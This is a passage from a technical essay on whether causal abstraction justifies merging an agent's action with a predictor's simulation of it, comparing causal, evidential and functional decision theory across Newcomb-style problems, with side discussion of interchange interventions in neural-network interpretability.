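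The argument depends on the high-level model recording the exact payoff. If the model recorded only whether the agent leaves with at least $1,000,000, keeping only S would work as an abstraction, and two values would be enough. The same is true if the modeller drops the payoff and keeps just the box. But neither model can represent the extra $1,000, so neither can help anyone decide whether to take it. A model that is never wrong by more than $1,000 might do well on measures of approximate abstraction, but its error would be the same $1,000 that the agent is deciding whether to take.

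Treating the payoff as a function instead of a variable changes little. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* defines an agent's utility as a function of the variables in the model, because how much an agent values an outcome is not another event that the outcome causes. But a utility function on the high-level states can depend only on what those states record. If M has the same value for (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the box is full in both, the function must give both the same utility.

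A two-valued variable fits perfectly as long as nobody intervenes, which is enough for EDT. Without hardware faults the copies always match, so the variable reproduces every observable combination of output, box and payoff, whichever values it gives to the mismatched settings.

A model can match all the observations and still be wrong about interventions. Xia and Bareinboim illustrate this with a drug that patients take in two doses. In their model, about 85 per cent of the patients who choose to take both doses recover, but only 50 per cent would recover if a doctor made everyone take both, because wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses and are the only ones the drug helps. They then build a high-level model with one variable for treatment, which gets every observed frequency right but predicts that 85 per cent would recover if everyone had to take the drug. They prove that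 a model that matches the observations will almost never match the interventions too, unless the modeller adds further assumptions. A long record of successful predictions would therefore not show that S and A can share a two-valued variable.

### What merging leaves out

Unlike the original model, a two-valued variable leaves out interventions on one copy alone and joint settings in which the copies differ. Merging the variables accounts for only one of these two losses.

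When M is the pair, setting A = 2 by itself has no counterpart, just as setting one person's vote has none in the election example. This doesn't undermine the causal argument, because some joint setting always has the same result. If the code one-boxes, setting A to 2 leaves S at 1, so the outcome is the same as for the joint setting (1, 2). If the code two-boxes, setting A to 2 changes nothing, so the outcome is the same as for (2, 2). An agent who does not know its own code can weight these two outcomes by their probabilities to get CDT's expected payoff for two-boxing.

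Removing the mismatched joint settings, by contrast, eliminates the payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0, which occur nowhere else in the model. No remaining setting can therefore replace the lost ones, and the case for two-boxing cannot be made without them.

Merging S and A does not remove the mismatched settings. Restricting the merged variable to 1 or 2 takes an additional step, perhaps using a value map that gives these settings no value, or leaving them off the list of allowed interventions. This step needs its own justification, which the common practice of merging variables does not provide.

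Parts of a system can be merged even if their outputs don't match. In actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. The actor outputs an action and the critic outputs a way of rating actions, so their outputs cannot match. Neither aims at the reward itself, but *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* argues that a faithful abstraction can represent the two as a single agent that does.

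### When it doesn't matter which copy differs

Some problems need fewer than four values. Suppose two copies of a program sit on a committee, and a project receives $1,000 for every yes vote. If only one copy votes yes, the project receives $1,000 regardless of which copy it was. The modeller can therefore replace the two votes with the number of yes votes, which is 0, 1 or 2. As in the averaging example, the two causes have equal weight.

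Because the copies run the same code, they vote the same way unless something interferes. The model still includes the value 1 because an intervention can produce a split vote, which has its own result. The abstraction no longer records which copy voted yes, but it allows the copies to vote differently.

The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way if we care only about the players' combined winnings. These are $2,000,000 if both cooperate, $2,000 if both defect, and $1,001,000 if only one defects, whichever player it is, so three values are enough. If the model must also show what the agent itself receives, it matters who defected, and the modeller needs four values, one for each combination of choices.

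The single variable may need only two values. If the committee funds the project only when both copies vote yes, the modeller can merge the other three settings of the votes into one value, "not funded". The split votes are still in the model, but they share a value with the unanimous no because they lead to the same decision. Xia and Bareinboim do this with their two-dose drug, where a patient who takes one dose counts as untreated, like a patient who takes none. In Newcomb's problem, a mismatched setting cannot share a value with a matched one, because their payoffs are never equal.

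## How do the definitions let a modeller rule out mismatched copies?

To keep the two-valued merged variable, a modeller has to exempt the mismatched settings, (1, 2) and (2, 1), from the test. Causal abstraction has three ways to do this: a list of allowed interventions, value maps that are undefined for some settings, and interventions that copy their values from another run of the system.

### A list of allowed interventions

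Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, make the list of allowed interventions part of the causal model, along with its equations and a probability distribution over outside influences. The list can leave out some possible interventions. Their example is a room with a window and two light bulbs. Someone who can unscrew the bulbs but can't reach the switch or cover the window can remove either bulb, both or neither. The list for this model contains those four options and none that turns a bulb on.

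A high-level model then has to match the low-level one only under the interventions on the list, so a shorter list makes a faithful summary easier to find. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their worked examples depend on keeping the list short, and that longer lists would make the transformations inexact.

One of those examples is a close precedent for matched copies. A system changes step by step until it settles, and the low-level model has a separate variable for each quantity at each moment. The high-level model has one variable per quantity, for the value at which it settles. The allowed interventions hold a quantity at the same value at every moment, so its copies always match. If someone forced a quantity to alternate between two values forever, it would never settle, and the high-level model would have no settled value to represent. Newcomb's problem is different because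 a mismatch between S and A still leads to a definite payoff.

*Abstracting Causal Models* describes the list as the interventions "that we care about for some reason or other", for example because we control them. In the original version of its election example, the list contains only interventions on the two advertisements, which the campaign can choose to run, and none on the votes.

The same paper uses a new list of allowed interventions to fix its energy example, in which changing only an object's mass changes both its kinetic and its potential energy but counts as setting neither. The list contains only the empty intervention and interventions that set velocity, height and mass together. Banning interventions on mass alone would not have been enough, because setting mass and velocity without height also causes a problem. An object of 1 kilogram moving at 4 metres per second has a kinetic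 energy of 8 joules, and so does one of 4 kilograms moving at 2 metres per second, so setting mass and velocity to either pair of values counts as setting the kinetic energy to 8 joules. But if the object is one metre up, its potential energy is 9.81 joules in the first case and 39.24 joules in the second, and the high-level model can't predict both from the same intervention.

We can rescue the merged variable M in the same way. Suppose the list for Newcomb's problem has three entries:

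- no intervention
- set S and A to 1
- set S and A to 2

The high-level model is the two-valued one, with M = D. With no intervention, both models give $1,000,000 if the code one-boxes and $1,000 if it two-boxes. Setting both outputs to 1, or both to 2, corresponds to setting M to that value, and the models again give the same payoff, so they match in every case where they have to.

The value map may still need to assign a value to the mismatched settings, but it no longer matters which. "Keep only A" and "keep only S", which both failed when every intervention counted, now pass and lead to the same high-level model.

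Beckers and Halpern would accept this as an abstraction relative to a list of interventions, but not as a constructive abstraction. A constructive abstraction must give the right result for every intervention that has a counterpart, even those the modeller doesn't care about. If M keeps only A, setting A alone to 2 corresponds to setting M to 2. Under that intervention, the low-level model gives $1,001,000 if the code one-boxes, but the high-level model gives $1,000.

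The stricter standard is justified because, with a short enough list of allowed interventions, almost anything can count as a summary of anything else. *Abstracting Causal Models* takes two unrelated models, allows only the empty intervention in each, and fixes all the outside influences, so each model has just one possible outcome. A map that sends every state of one model to the single outcome of the other then satisfies the definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, in both directions. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), which uses a different mathematical framework for causality, considers all possible interventions. A modeller who adopts that standard can't exempt mismatched settings by leaving them off a list.

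The list therefore makes the exclusion of mismatched copies easy to see but doesn't explain it. One possible reason is that nobody standing at the boxes can make the copies disagree, but the same list would satisfy the definition even if the modeller had no reason for the exclusion.

### Value maps with gaps

A modeller can also exclude mismatched settings by leaving the value map undefined for them. Beckers and Halpern require the map to cover every setting of a cell, but Geiger and colleagues relax this requirement "for more flexibility". The map can then send (1, 1) to M = 1 and (2, 2) to M = 2, and be undefined for (1, 2) and (2, 1).

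Gaps of this kind are often sensible. In an example by Geiger and colleagues, two input neurons of a network encode one of three shapes. Each shape has its own pair of activation values, and every other pair is meaningless because it encodes no shape. It's less obvious that (1, 2) is meaningless, because each copy has given a valid output. The only problem is that the outputs differ, so "the algorithm" has no single output.

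The gaps also affect how interventions translate, because an intervention's counterpart depends on the high-level values of all the states compatible with it. The empty intervention is compatible with every state, including those in which S = 1 and A = 2, where the value map is undefined.

Geiger and colleagues say in a footnote that if the value map is undefined for even one compatible state in such cases, the required match between low-level and high-level states fails. They mention two alternatives. The first requires every compatible state to map to a permitted high-level state, and the mismatched states fail this test. The second sends all undefined states to a special extra value, which no ordinary high-level state has. Under all three conventions, "no intervention" has no counterpart.

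This side effect is serious because the models no longer have to agree about what happens without an intervention. Only the settings (1, 1) and (2, 2) of the cell still have counterparts, and both replace the equation for M, so the test never checks that equation. We could change it from M = D to M = 3 − D, so that one-boxing code outputs 2 and two-boxing code outputs 1, and the high-level model would still pass.

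Geiger and colleagues do not seem to intend this result. In their main example, a network takes two pairs of shapes and outputs true if the shapes are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Each of the four positions can hold one of three shapes, so there are 81 inputs. They say that all 81 interventions that set only the inputs have counterparts. But those interventions leave the hidden neurons unset, and most of the values hidden neurons could take are undefined, so under the footnote's convention none of the 81 should have a counterpart.

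If we ignore undefined states, "no intervention" has the right counterpart, because the matched states cover every high-level state. But setting A to 2 and leaving S alone then translates as setting M to 2, because the compatible states have S = 1 or S = 2, and only those with S = 2 are matched.

This translation treats fixing the agent's output as fixing the algorithm's output everywhere, which a defender of FDT might welcome. But if the code one-boxes, the low-level model again gives $1,001,000 and the high-level model gives $1,000. The models agree only if S was already 2.

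Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, avoid both problems by considering only low-level interventions that set whole cells. Setting A alone then needs no translation, because A is only part of a cell. "No intervention" sets no cells, so it can translate to the high-level intervention that sets no variables.

| Low-level intervention | Any undefined state blocks translation | Ignore undefined states | Set whole cells only |
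|---|---|---|---|
| None | no counterpart | none | none |
| S = 1 and A = 1 | M = 1 | M = 1 | M = 1 |
| S = 2 and A = 2 | M = 2 | M = 2 | M = 2 |
| A = 2 alone | no counterpart | M = 2 | not considered |
| S = 1 and A = 2 | no counterpart | no counterpart | no counterpart |
| *Does M pass?* | *yes, but without a check on its equation* | *no* | *yes* |

The last column leaves exactly the three interventions on our earlier list. Restricting interventions to whole cells rules out changing one copy alone, and the gaps in the value map rule out setting both copies at once to mismatched values. A modeller who filled the gaps would again have four payoffs but only two values.

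### Copying settings from another run

So far the modeller has chosen the exclusions by hand. Interchange interventions seem to offer a principled way of choosing them. An interchange intervention runs a system on one input but fixes some of its variables at the values they take on another input. Researchers use these interventions to work out what the parts of a neural network represent.

Geiger and colleagues use the definitions to construct value maps. The modeller chooses the cells and says what the inputs mean, then runs both models on each input. The map takes each cell's setting in the low-level run to the value of the corresponding high-level variable in the high-level run. It is undefined for settings that no input produces.

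A network described by Geiger, Harding and Icard shows why this can be useful. It compares pairs of inputs that are each 0 or 1. For the first pair, x₁ and x₂, one hidden unit outputs x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and a second unit does the same with x₂ − x₁. The two units output (0, 0) if the inputs are equal, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if they differ. The high-level variable records whether the inputs are equal, and the value map sets it according to whether the two units are equal. The map would therefore also assign "equal" to (1, 1). But the next layer uses only the sum of the two units, so it would treat (1, 1) as a difference, and the two models would disagree. No input produces (1, 1), so an interchange intervention on the pair never causes this disagreement.

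For the merged variable, we can treat the code D as the input. Running the model with D = 1 gives (1, 1), and D = 2 gives (2, 2). The construction assigns these settings the values 1 and 2 and leaves (1, 2) and (2, 1) undefined. If we run the model with D = 1 but copy the whole cell {S, A} from a run with D = 2, the box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. The reverse swap gives $1,000,000. Both results match the high-level model's predictions.

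This looks like what a defender of the merged variable needs. The mismatched settings are excluded because the system never produces them, not because anyone banned them by hand.

But mismatched copies are ruled out only because S and A were already in one cell. The basic definition of an interchange intervention lets us copy any variables except the inputs. Suppose we run the model with D = 2 and copy only S from a run with D = 1. Then S = 1 and A = 2, the box is full, and the agent gets $1,001,000. Both values come from ordinary runs of the code, and together they give the payoff that causal decision theorists appeal to.

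If each output had a separate cell, the construction would give a meaning to both values of S and both values of A, and interchange interventions would produce all four combinations. With a shared cell, only the matched pairs have a meaning. Mismatched settings have no meaning because we put S and A in one cell, so we can't use their lack of meaning to argue that S and A belong in one cell.

The construction doesn't check whether the contents of a cell are copies of anything, either. Take a version of the smoking lesion in which a medical condition always causes both smoking and cancer, and neither occurs without it. If we treat the condition as the input and put smoking and cancer in one cell, only two settings get a meaning: smoking with cancer, and neither. Interchange interventions on the whole cell will then never reveal a mistake. But an agent who treated the merged variable as its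 act would give up smoking to avoid cancer, which FDT recommends against. To justify merging the outputs of an agent and its simulation but not smoking and cancer, FDT's defenders need a reason other than this test.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm if a modeller may re-encode the network's internal states in an arbitrarily complicated way before dividing them into cells. They also trained re-encodings for language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, but they still matched the algorithm on every interchange intervention tested. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without a prior assumption about how networks encode information. The merged variable needs no complicated encoding, so their theorem does not count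 against it directly. But it too passes the test only because of the modeller's prior assumption about which variables belong together.

### Are combinations that never occur fair tests?

A modeller might reply that mismatched settings are bad tests whichever cells we choose. If a system never enters a state by itself, its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Researchers who intervene on neural networks have recently faced this problem because their methods produce such states all the time.

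*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometrical proof that swapping coordinates between natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. For almost any other shape, enough swaps of this kind will also produce an unnatural state. The exception is a rectangle (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) with sides parallel to the axes, because it contains every combination of its coordinates. The two outputs are an extreme case. Their natural settings, (1, 1) and (2, 2), are opposite corners of a square, and swapping a single coordinate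 between them gives (1, 2) or (2, 1), neither of which is natural.

Grant and colleagues consider some such states harmless because the rest of the network ignores whatever is unusual about them. Others are "pernicious" because they activate a pathway that natural inputs never use. In one small network, the researchers shifted the internal state for class B by the average difference between classes A and B. The network then output A, as hoped, but in one of the two cases it did so only through a unit that had been inactive on every natural input. An experimenter who checked only the output would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the mechanism.

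Mismatched outputs don't fit either description well. They aren't harmless in this sense, because they change the payoff, but they don't activate a hidden pathway in the five-variable model. A forecast of one-boxing fills the box and taking both boxes adds $1,000, just as in ordinary runs, except that now both happen in the same run.

Combinations like this are also the hardest for current methods to classify. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew which of about 1.4 million interventions depended on one. Their detector forces the neurons downstream of an intervention back into the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the network's decision disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside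 their natural ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version did better for some models and tasks but not others, and Liu and Chen describe detecting such combinations as a problem that is still open.

The dispute over S and A is about whether mismatched settings should count even though everyone agrees that they do not occur in normal runs, so even a perfect detector would not resolve it. Grant and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the claim being tested, and that no list of harmless states could suit every claim. Matched settings are enough to test the claim that the code determines the payoff. But only a mismatched setting can test the claim that the box depends on the simulation's output and not on the agent's, because matched settings never separate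 the two outputs. The causal argument for two-boxing depends on this second claim.

Geiger, Harding and Icard build one way of ruling out mismatched copies into their terminology. In their account, constructive abstraction concerns interventions constrained by what actually happens when the system runs on its inputs, whereas more general transformations also allow unnatural interventions. This restriction is reasonable for explaining how a network computes its answers, but it does not follow that an agent deciding what to do should accept it.

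### What a matched-only list can hide

An example in *Abstracting Causal Models* shows how much causal information a modeller can lose by ruling out mismatched settings. It has two models, each with two variables, X₁ and X₂, that can be 0 or 1. In the first model, X₁ causes X₂ through the equation X₂ = X₁. In the second, the variables are independent, and each gets its value from its own outside source. The first model allows only interventions that set X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value.

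Setting X₁ to 0 in the first model gives (0, 0), and so does setting both variables to 0 in the second. Using 1 instead gives (1, 1) in both models. If we pair up the interventions this way, each model counts as a transformation of the other, whatever the probabilities of the outside influences, even though only one of them contains a causal link.

Neither list includes "no intervention", and the second list can't include it, because if nobody intervenes, the independent variables can differ, which never happens in the first model.

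Beckers and Halpern accept that the two models work the same way as far as these interventions go. They object to the pairing, which leaves every state unchanged but translates setting X₁ in one model as setting both variables in the other. Once the value maps determine the translation, setting X₁ in one model can correspond only to setting X₁ in the other, so the models are no longer interchangeable.

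This remedy doesn't affect the merged variable, M. Under the derived translation, setting S and A to 1 still corresponds to setting M to 1, and M can still obscure whether a causal link exists. To see this, we can keep Newcomb's payoffs and the agent's equation, A = D, and change only how the predictor arrives at S.

| How the predictor arrives at S | If nobody intervenes | Set S and A to 1 | Set S and A to 2 | Set A alone to 2, with one-boxing code |
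|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the agent choose (S = A) | always matched | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Runs the agent's code (S = D) | always matched | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Tosses a coin | matched half the time | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 or $1,000 |

If the list contains only the two matched settings, the same two-valued model summarises all three predictors. An agent who treated M as its act would then one-box even against the coin-tosser, although its choice and the forecast are unrelated. Adding "no intervention" to the list rules out the coin-tosser, because the box is sometimes full when the agent two-boxes. A modeller who adopts a convention on which "no intervention" has no counterpart can't rule out the coin-tosser this way.

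Even with that addition, the list doesn't distinguish the first predictor from the second. CDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor fills the box after watching the choice, because taking one box then causes the million to be there, but it recommends two-boxing if the predictor ran the code beforehand. The only intervention in the table that distinguishes these cases is setting A alone, which a matched-only list leaves out.

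## What if the two copies receive different inputs?

A program run twice gives the same output only if it gets the same input both times. If the box is opaque, the simulation and the agent get the same description of the choice, so a working program gives the same answer in both runs. If the agent can see what the predictor has done, the two inputs may differ.

The two copies can receive different inputs in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if she predicts that the agent would take that box alone *on seeing it full*. A predictor who uses a simulation can test this by showing the simulated agent a full box. The real agent receives the same input if the second box is full. If it is empty, the inputs differ, and the same code may give different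 outputs even though both machines are working correctly.

The code D now has to specify a whole policy, with an act for each thing the agent might see. If D(full) is the code's output on seeing a full box, the equations become:

- S = D(full)
- B = full if S = 1, and empty if S = 2
- A = D(B)

The payoff works as before. The last column of the table gives the average payoff of each of the four possible policies if one forecast in a hundred is wrong.

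| Policy | S | B | A | Payoff | Average payoff with a 99% predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 1 | full | 1 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| One-box only if the box is full | 1 | full | 1 | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | 2 | empty | 1 | $0 | $10,010 |
| Always two-box | 2 | empty | 2 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The third policy produces a mismatched setting, S = 2 and A = 1, without any fault or intervention. When the box was opaque, the unaltered equations never produced a mismatch.

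### A loop between the output and the box

Suppose a modeller again merges S and A into M. M affects the box, B, because the predictor fills it according to the output. B also affects M, because the agent looks before choosing. The merged equations are M = D(B) and B = full if M = 1, or empty if M = 2. Neither can be solved before the other.

Xia and Bareinboim rule out this kind of cell. They require the cells to have a causal order, in which every arrow between cells runs from an earlier cell to a later one, but here the arrows lead from S to B and then back to A. Their later theory keeps this requirement, although it relaxes the rule about which values a modeller may merge.

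The order depends on the arrows, not on clock times. In the opaque version, M also spans two times, but no arrow runs from B to A, so the order is D, M, B, P. Similarly, patients in Xia and Bareinboim's drug example take two doses a month apart, but one treatment variable can cover both because nothing outside the cell carries an effect from the first dose to the second. If a doctor measured each patient's response to the first dose and used it to decide on the second, the measurement would create a loop.

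A modeller could restore the order by putting the box in the cell as well. The merged variable would then need at least three values, because working machines now produce three different payoffs. It would also describe a history of forecast, box and choice, which is more than "what the algorithm outputs".

### Two solutions, or none

Geiger and colleagues allow loops, and note that abstraction generally creates them even when the low-level model has none. Equations with a loop may have several solutions or none. In one of their examples, X is 6 if Y is true and 0 if Y is false. If Y is true exactly when X is greater than 5, there are two solutions, X = 6 with Y true and X = 0 with Y false. If Y is true exactly when X is 5 or less, there are no solutions. Their definition of abstraction therefore requires the value maps to turn the set of solutions of the low-level model into exactly the set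 of solutions of the high-level one.

Some loops pass this test. The bubble sort algorithm goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. For each position in the list, Geiger and colleagues merge the values it holds on successive passes into one variable. These merged variables depend on one another in both directions. But each position eventually holds the same item on every pass, and if the variables record only that item, the resulting model maps unsorted lists to sorted ones.

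The merged variable M fails the test for two of the four policies.

Suppose the agent takes one box only if it sees that the box is full. The detailed model then has one outcome. The simulated agent sees a full box and takes only that box, so the predictor fills the real box, and the real agent also takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. The merged model has this solution too, with M = 1 and a full box. But M = 2 with an empty box also satisfies both equations, because the agent two-boxes when the box is empty and the predictor leaves the box empty when the algorithm's output is 2. In this second solution, which never happens in the detailed model, the agent gets $1,000.

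The extra solution appears because the merged equations omit what the predictor showed the simulation. Suppose she had shown it an empty box, and filled the real one only if the simulation took that box alone. The detailed equation would be S = D(empty), and this policy would lead to an empty box and $1,000. Merging S and A gives the same pair of equations for this predictor as for the original one. Each solution is correct for one of the two predictors, but we can't tell from the merged model which predictor we have.

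Suppose the policy is to two-box if the box is full and one-box if it is empty. In the detailed model, the simulation two-boxes, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The merged model has no solution, because if M = 1, the box is full and the policy outputs 2, and if M = 2, the box is empty and the policy outputs 1.

If the value map is undefined for mismatched settings, the merged model fails here under every convention that Geiger and colleagues give for undefined states. If we ignored those states, we would be comparing two empty sets, and the model would pass without predicting anything. Allowing fewer interventions doesn't help either, because the mismatch occurs without any intervention, so the modeller would have to exclude the policy itself.

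Philosophers have already discussed this policy in a looser version of the transparent problem, where the predictor fills the box if and only if she predicts that the agent will one-box, whatever it sees. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent who one-boxes exactly when the million is absent would falsify every prediction, so the predictor could not be accurate. They cite one author who bans agents from following such policies. Their own solution is to have the predictor forecast the agent's response to one particular observation. More generally, they let accurate predictions depend on the agent's policy and not on its act. Merging S and A undoes this solution because it makes the box depend on the act again.

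The loop alone does not cause the problem. If M records the pair (S, A), there is still a loop between M and B, but the box depends only on the first member of the pair and affects only the second. Every policy then has exactly one solution, and the contrary policy gives (2, 1). *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of graphs with such loops. In these graphs, an arrow runs from one cluster to another if any member of the first affects any member of the second. A graph of clusters is legitimate if it fits some loop-free graph of the individual variables, which it does unless it has a loop made up entirely of single-variable clusters. The loop between {S, A} and B is therefore allowed, because {S, A} has two members. The paper also gives rules for reasoning about interventions on whole clusters. But the variables in a cluster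 keep all their values, so the result supports having M record the pair, not a single output.

### Merging the policies

A better approach is to merge what the two copies have in common, which is the policy, and then to apply it to each copy's own input. Let G_S be the policy that the predictor's machine stores and G_A the policy that the agent's machine stores. Both equal D. Merging them into one variable, G, gives these equations:

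- G = D
- S = G(full)
- B = full if S = 1, and empty if S = 2
- A = G(B)

The order is now D, G, S, B, A, P, with no loop, because nothing lies causally between the two stored policies. The four values of G give the four rows of the first table. When the box is opaque, there is only one possible observation, so a policy is just a single act, and it is easy to miss the difference between merging policies and merging outputs.

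S and A remain separate variables below G, so this model can also represent a cosmic ray that flips one output. G resembles F, the logical node, in that respect, but unlike F it represents something physical, the two records of a program. Merging the policies doesn't favour one-boxing by itself, because CDT can still set A alone.

FDT uses a separate node for each input. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, an agent who sees a full box sets its decision function's output for a full box, and an agent who sees an empty box sets the output for an empty one. The simulation's output depends only on the full-box node. Setting that node to 1 fills the box and yields $1,000,000, while setting it to 2 empties the box and leaves at most $1,000. FDT therefore recommends that an agent who sees the million leave the thousand behind. The empty-box node doesn't affect the forecast, so an agent who finds the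 box empty may as well take the thousand. Together these choices form the policy "one-box only if the box is full", for which the merged output had two solutions.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to have the agent choose a whole policy at once, which matters only in certain multi-agent problems. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this "policy selection" and traces the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) and to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009).

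### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues represent policies in mechanised causal graphs, where every ordinary variable has an additional parent, its mechanism, whose value is the rule for how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of the agent's act is its policy, written Ã. In the transparent problem, an arrow runs from Ã to the mechanism of the prediction, because a good predictor's forecasts depend on the policy. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees the result. No arrow leads back to Ã, so there is no loop, however the agent responds to what it sees.

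The graph also gives a compact description of the three decision theories. Let E stand for the expected value, do(…) for an intervention, and b for what the agent sees in the box. Each theory picks the option with the highest value of its own formula:

- EDT: E[P | A = a, B = b]
- CDT: E[P | do(A = a), B = b]
- FDT: E[P | do(Ã = ã)]

EDT and CDT both take the observation into account. If the agent sees a full box, they compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and recommend taking both boxes. FDT's formula does not condition on the observation B = b, so FDT compares average payoffs over everything the agent might see. The highest of these, in the last column of the first table, is $990,010.

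MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if it chooses a policy without conditioning on the observation. They prefer this word to "policy selection" because an agent can choose a policy and still condition on the observation. For example, an agent that compared policies but counted only the cases in which the box is full would value a policy of two-boxing at $1,001,000, because it would ignore the 99 cases in 100 where that policy leads to an empty box.

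Evidential, causal and functional theories can each be updateless or "updateful", which makes six theories. In the table, plain EDT and CDT are updateful and plain FDT is updateless.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
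| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the recommendation depends only on whether the theory is updateless. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT one-boxes there because it doesn't update on the observation, not because of its special notion of dependence between copies. An updateless CDT, which uses ordinary physical causation, would also one-box.

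Many people find it absurd to leave $1,000 on the table when they can already see the million, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that two-boxing is the most common view. They reply that followers of CDT and EDT would commit to one-boxing if someone warned them in advance, and that an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold. They also compare the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a dying person from the desert only if she predicts that the person will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city. Paying after reaching the city is like leaving the $1,000 beside a full box, yet many people who would take both boxes think the hitchhiker should pay. Some causal decision theorists still disagree, accepting that it can be rational to want to bind oneself beforehand and also rational to take both boxes if one has not done so.

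### Two machines, two stored policies

The result for updateless CDT relies on the arrow from the agent's policy to the prediction, which is appropriate when the predictor examines the agent's own machine. A predictor who simulates the agent runs her own copy of the program, so there are two physical variables, G_S and G_A, with D as their common source. Setting G_A changes only what the agent does.

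Suppose the agent's program is "one-box only if the box is full", and someone changes it to "always two-box" after the predictor has copied it. The simulation still one-boxes, so the predictor fills the box, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,001,000. An updateless CDT that sets only G_A, the agent's program, will recommend "always two-box" because it pays $1,000 more than always one-boxing, whatever the predictor's copy does.

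The same ambiguity arose with the twins. For an intervention that changes the policy on only one machine, MacDermott and colleagues draw a common cause with separate arrows to the two policies, and updateless CDT defects. FDT needs a logical intervention instead. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effects of a logical intervention from observation and experiment.

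The merged variable G raises the familiar difficulty at a different place in the model. The predictor's copy and the agent's copy each store one of four policies, which gives sixteen joint settings. In eight of them, the two policies prescribe the same action for a full box. G can then take the agent's policy as its value, even if the policies differ for an empty box, because the simulation is never shown an empty box. In the other eight, the policies prescribe different actions for a full box. In four of those, the agent receives $1,001,000, which no single policy can earn from an accurate simulation. A modeller who wants G to have only four values has to exempt all eight from the test.

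## Is it impossible to set the two copies to different outputs?

A merged variable, whether it stands for outputs or policies, omits the settings in which the copies disagree, and that omission needs a justification. The best reason for leaving a setting out of a model is that it could not occur. For example, a model of a person's weight doesn't need a setting in which she weighs both 70 kilograms and 300 pounds. If it were impossible in the same way for the copies to differ, a two-valued variable would cover every possible setting.

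Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT relies on "impossible interventions" because it breaks too many of the links between an agent's act and its surroundings, including the link between the agent and an accurate copy of it.

### Perfect predictors that make mistakes

Their example is Carl, who follows CDT and faces a perfect predictor. He takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and gets $1,000. Asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, he says he would have got nothing. Carl is certain that the predictor never errs, but to judge one-boxing he imagines a case in which it did. He changes his own act and keeps the box empty, which is the mismatched setting S = 2, A = 1.

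Such hypotheticals can leave an agent much worse off in a dilemma called Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularised in 1978. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He goes to the city listed in his appointment book, which is based on a perfect prediction of where she will be. She can stay, or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she values survival at $1,000,000.

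| Forecast | Agent's choice | Payoff | Kind of setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | stay | $0 | matched |
| Aleppo | stay | $1,000,000 | mismatched |
| Damascus | flee | $999,000 | mismatched |
| Aleppo | flee | −$1,000 | matched |

If only the matched settings count, staying is better by $1,000, so FDT recommends it. CDT holds the forecast fixed, so its advice depends on what Carl expects. If he expects to stay, he expects Death in Damascus, and fleeing looks better by $999,000. Once he plans to flee, staying looks better by $1,001,000. The philosopher James Joyce proposes that Carl should settle where the two options look equally good, which happens when he gives staying a probability of 50.05 per cent and each option looks worth $499,500.

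Now someone offers Carl a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict the coin, so an agent who lets it decide has an even chance of surviving. The agent also has an even chance of paying for the journey, which makes the toss worth $499,500. Carl already values his other options at that much, so he doesn't buy the coin, even though he fully believes he will die without it.

This is strong evidence that evaluating acts by settings one is sure will not occur can be a mistake, but not yet that those settings are impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that Carl's factual beliefs are correct and that he expects Death to meet him wherever he goes. They object to the hypotheticals he consults when he chooses.

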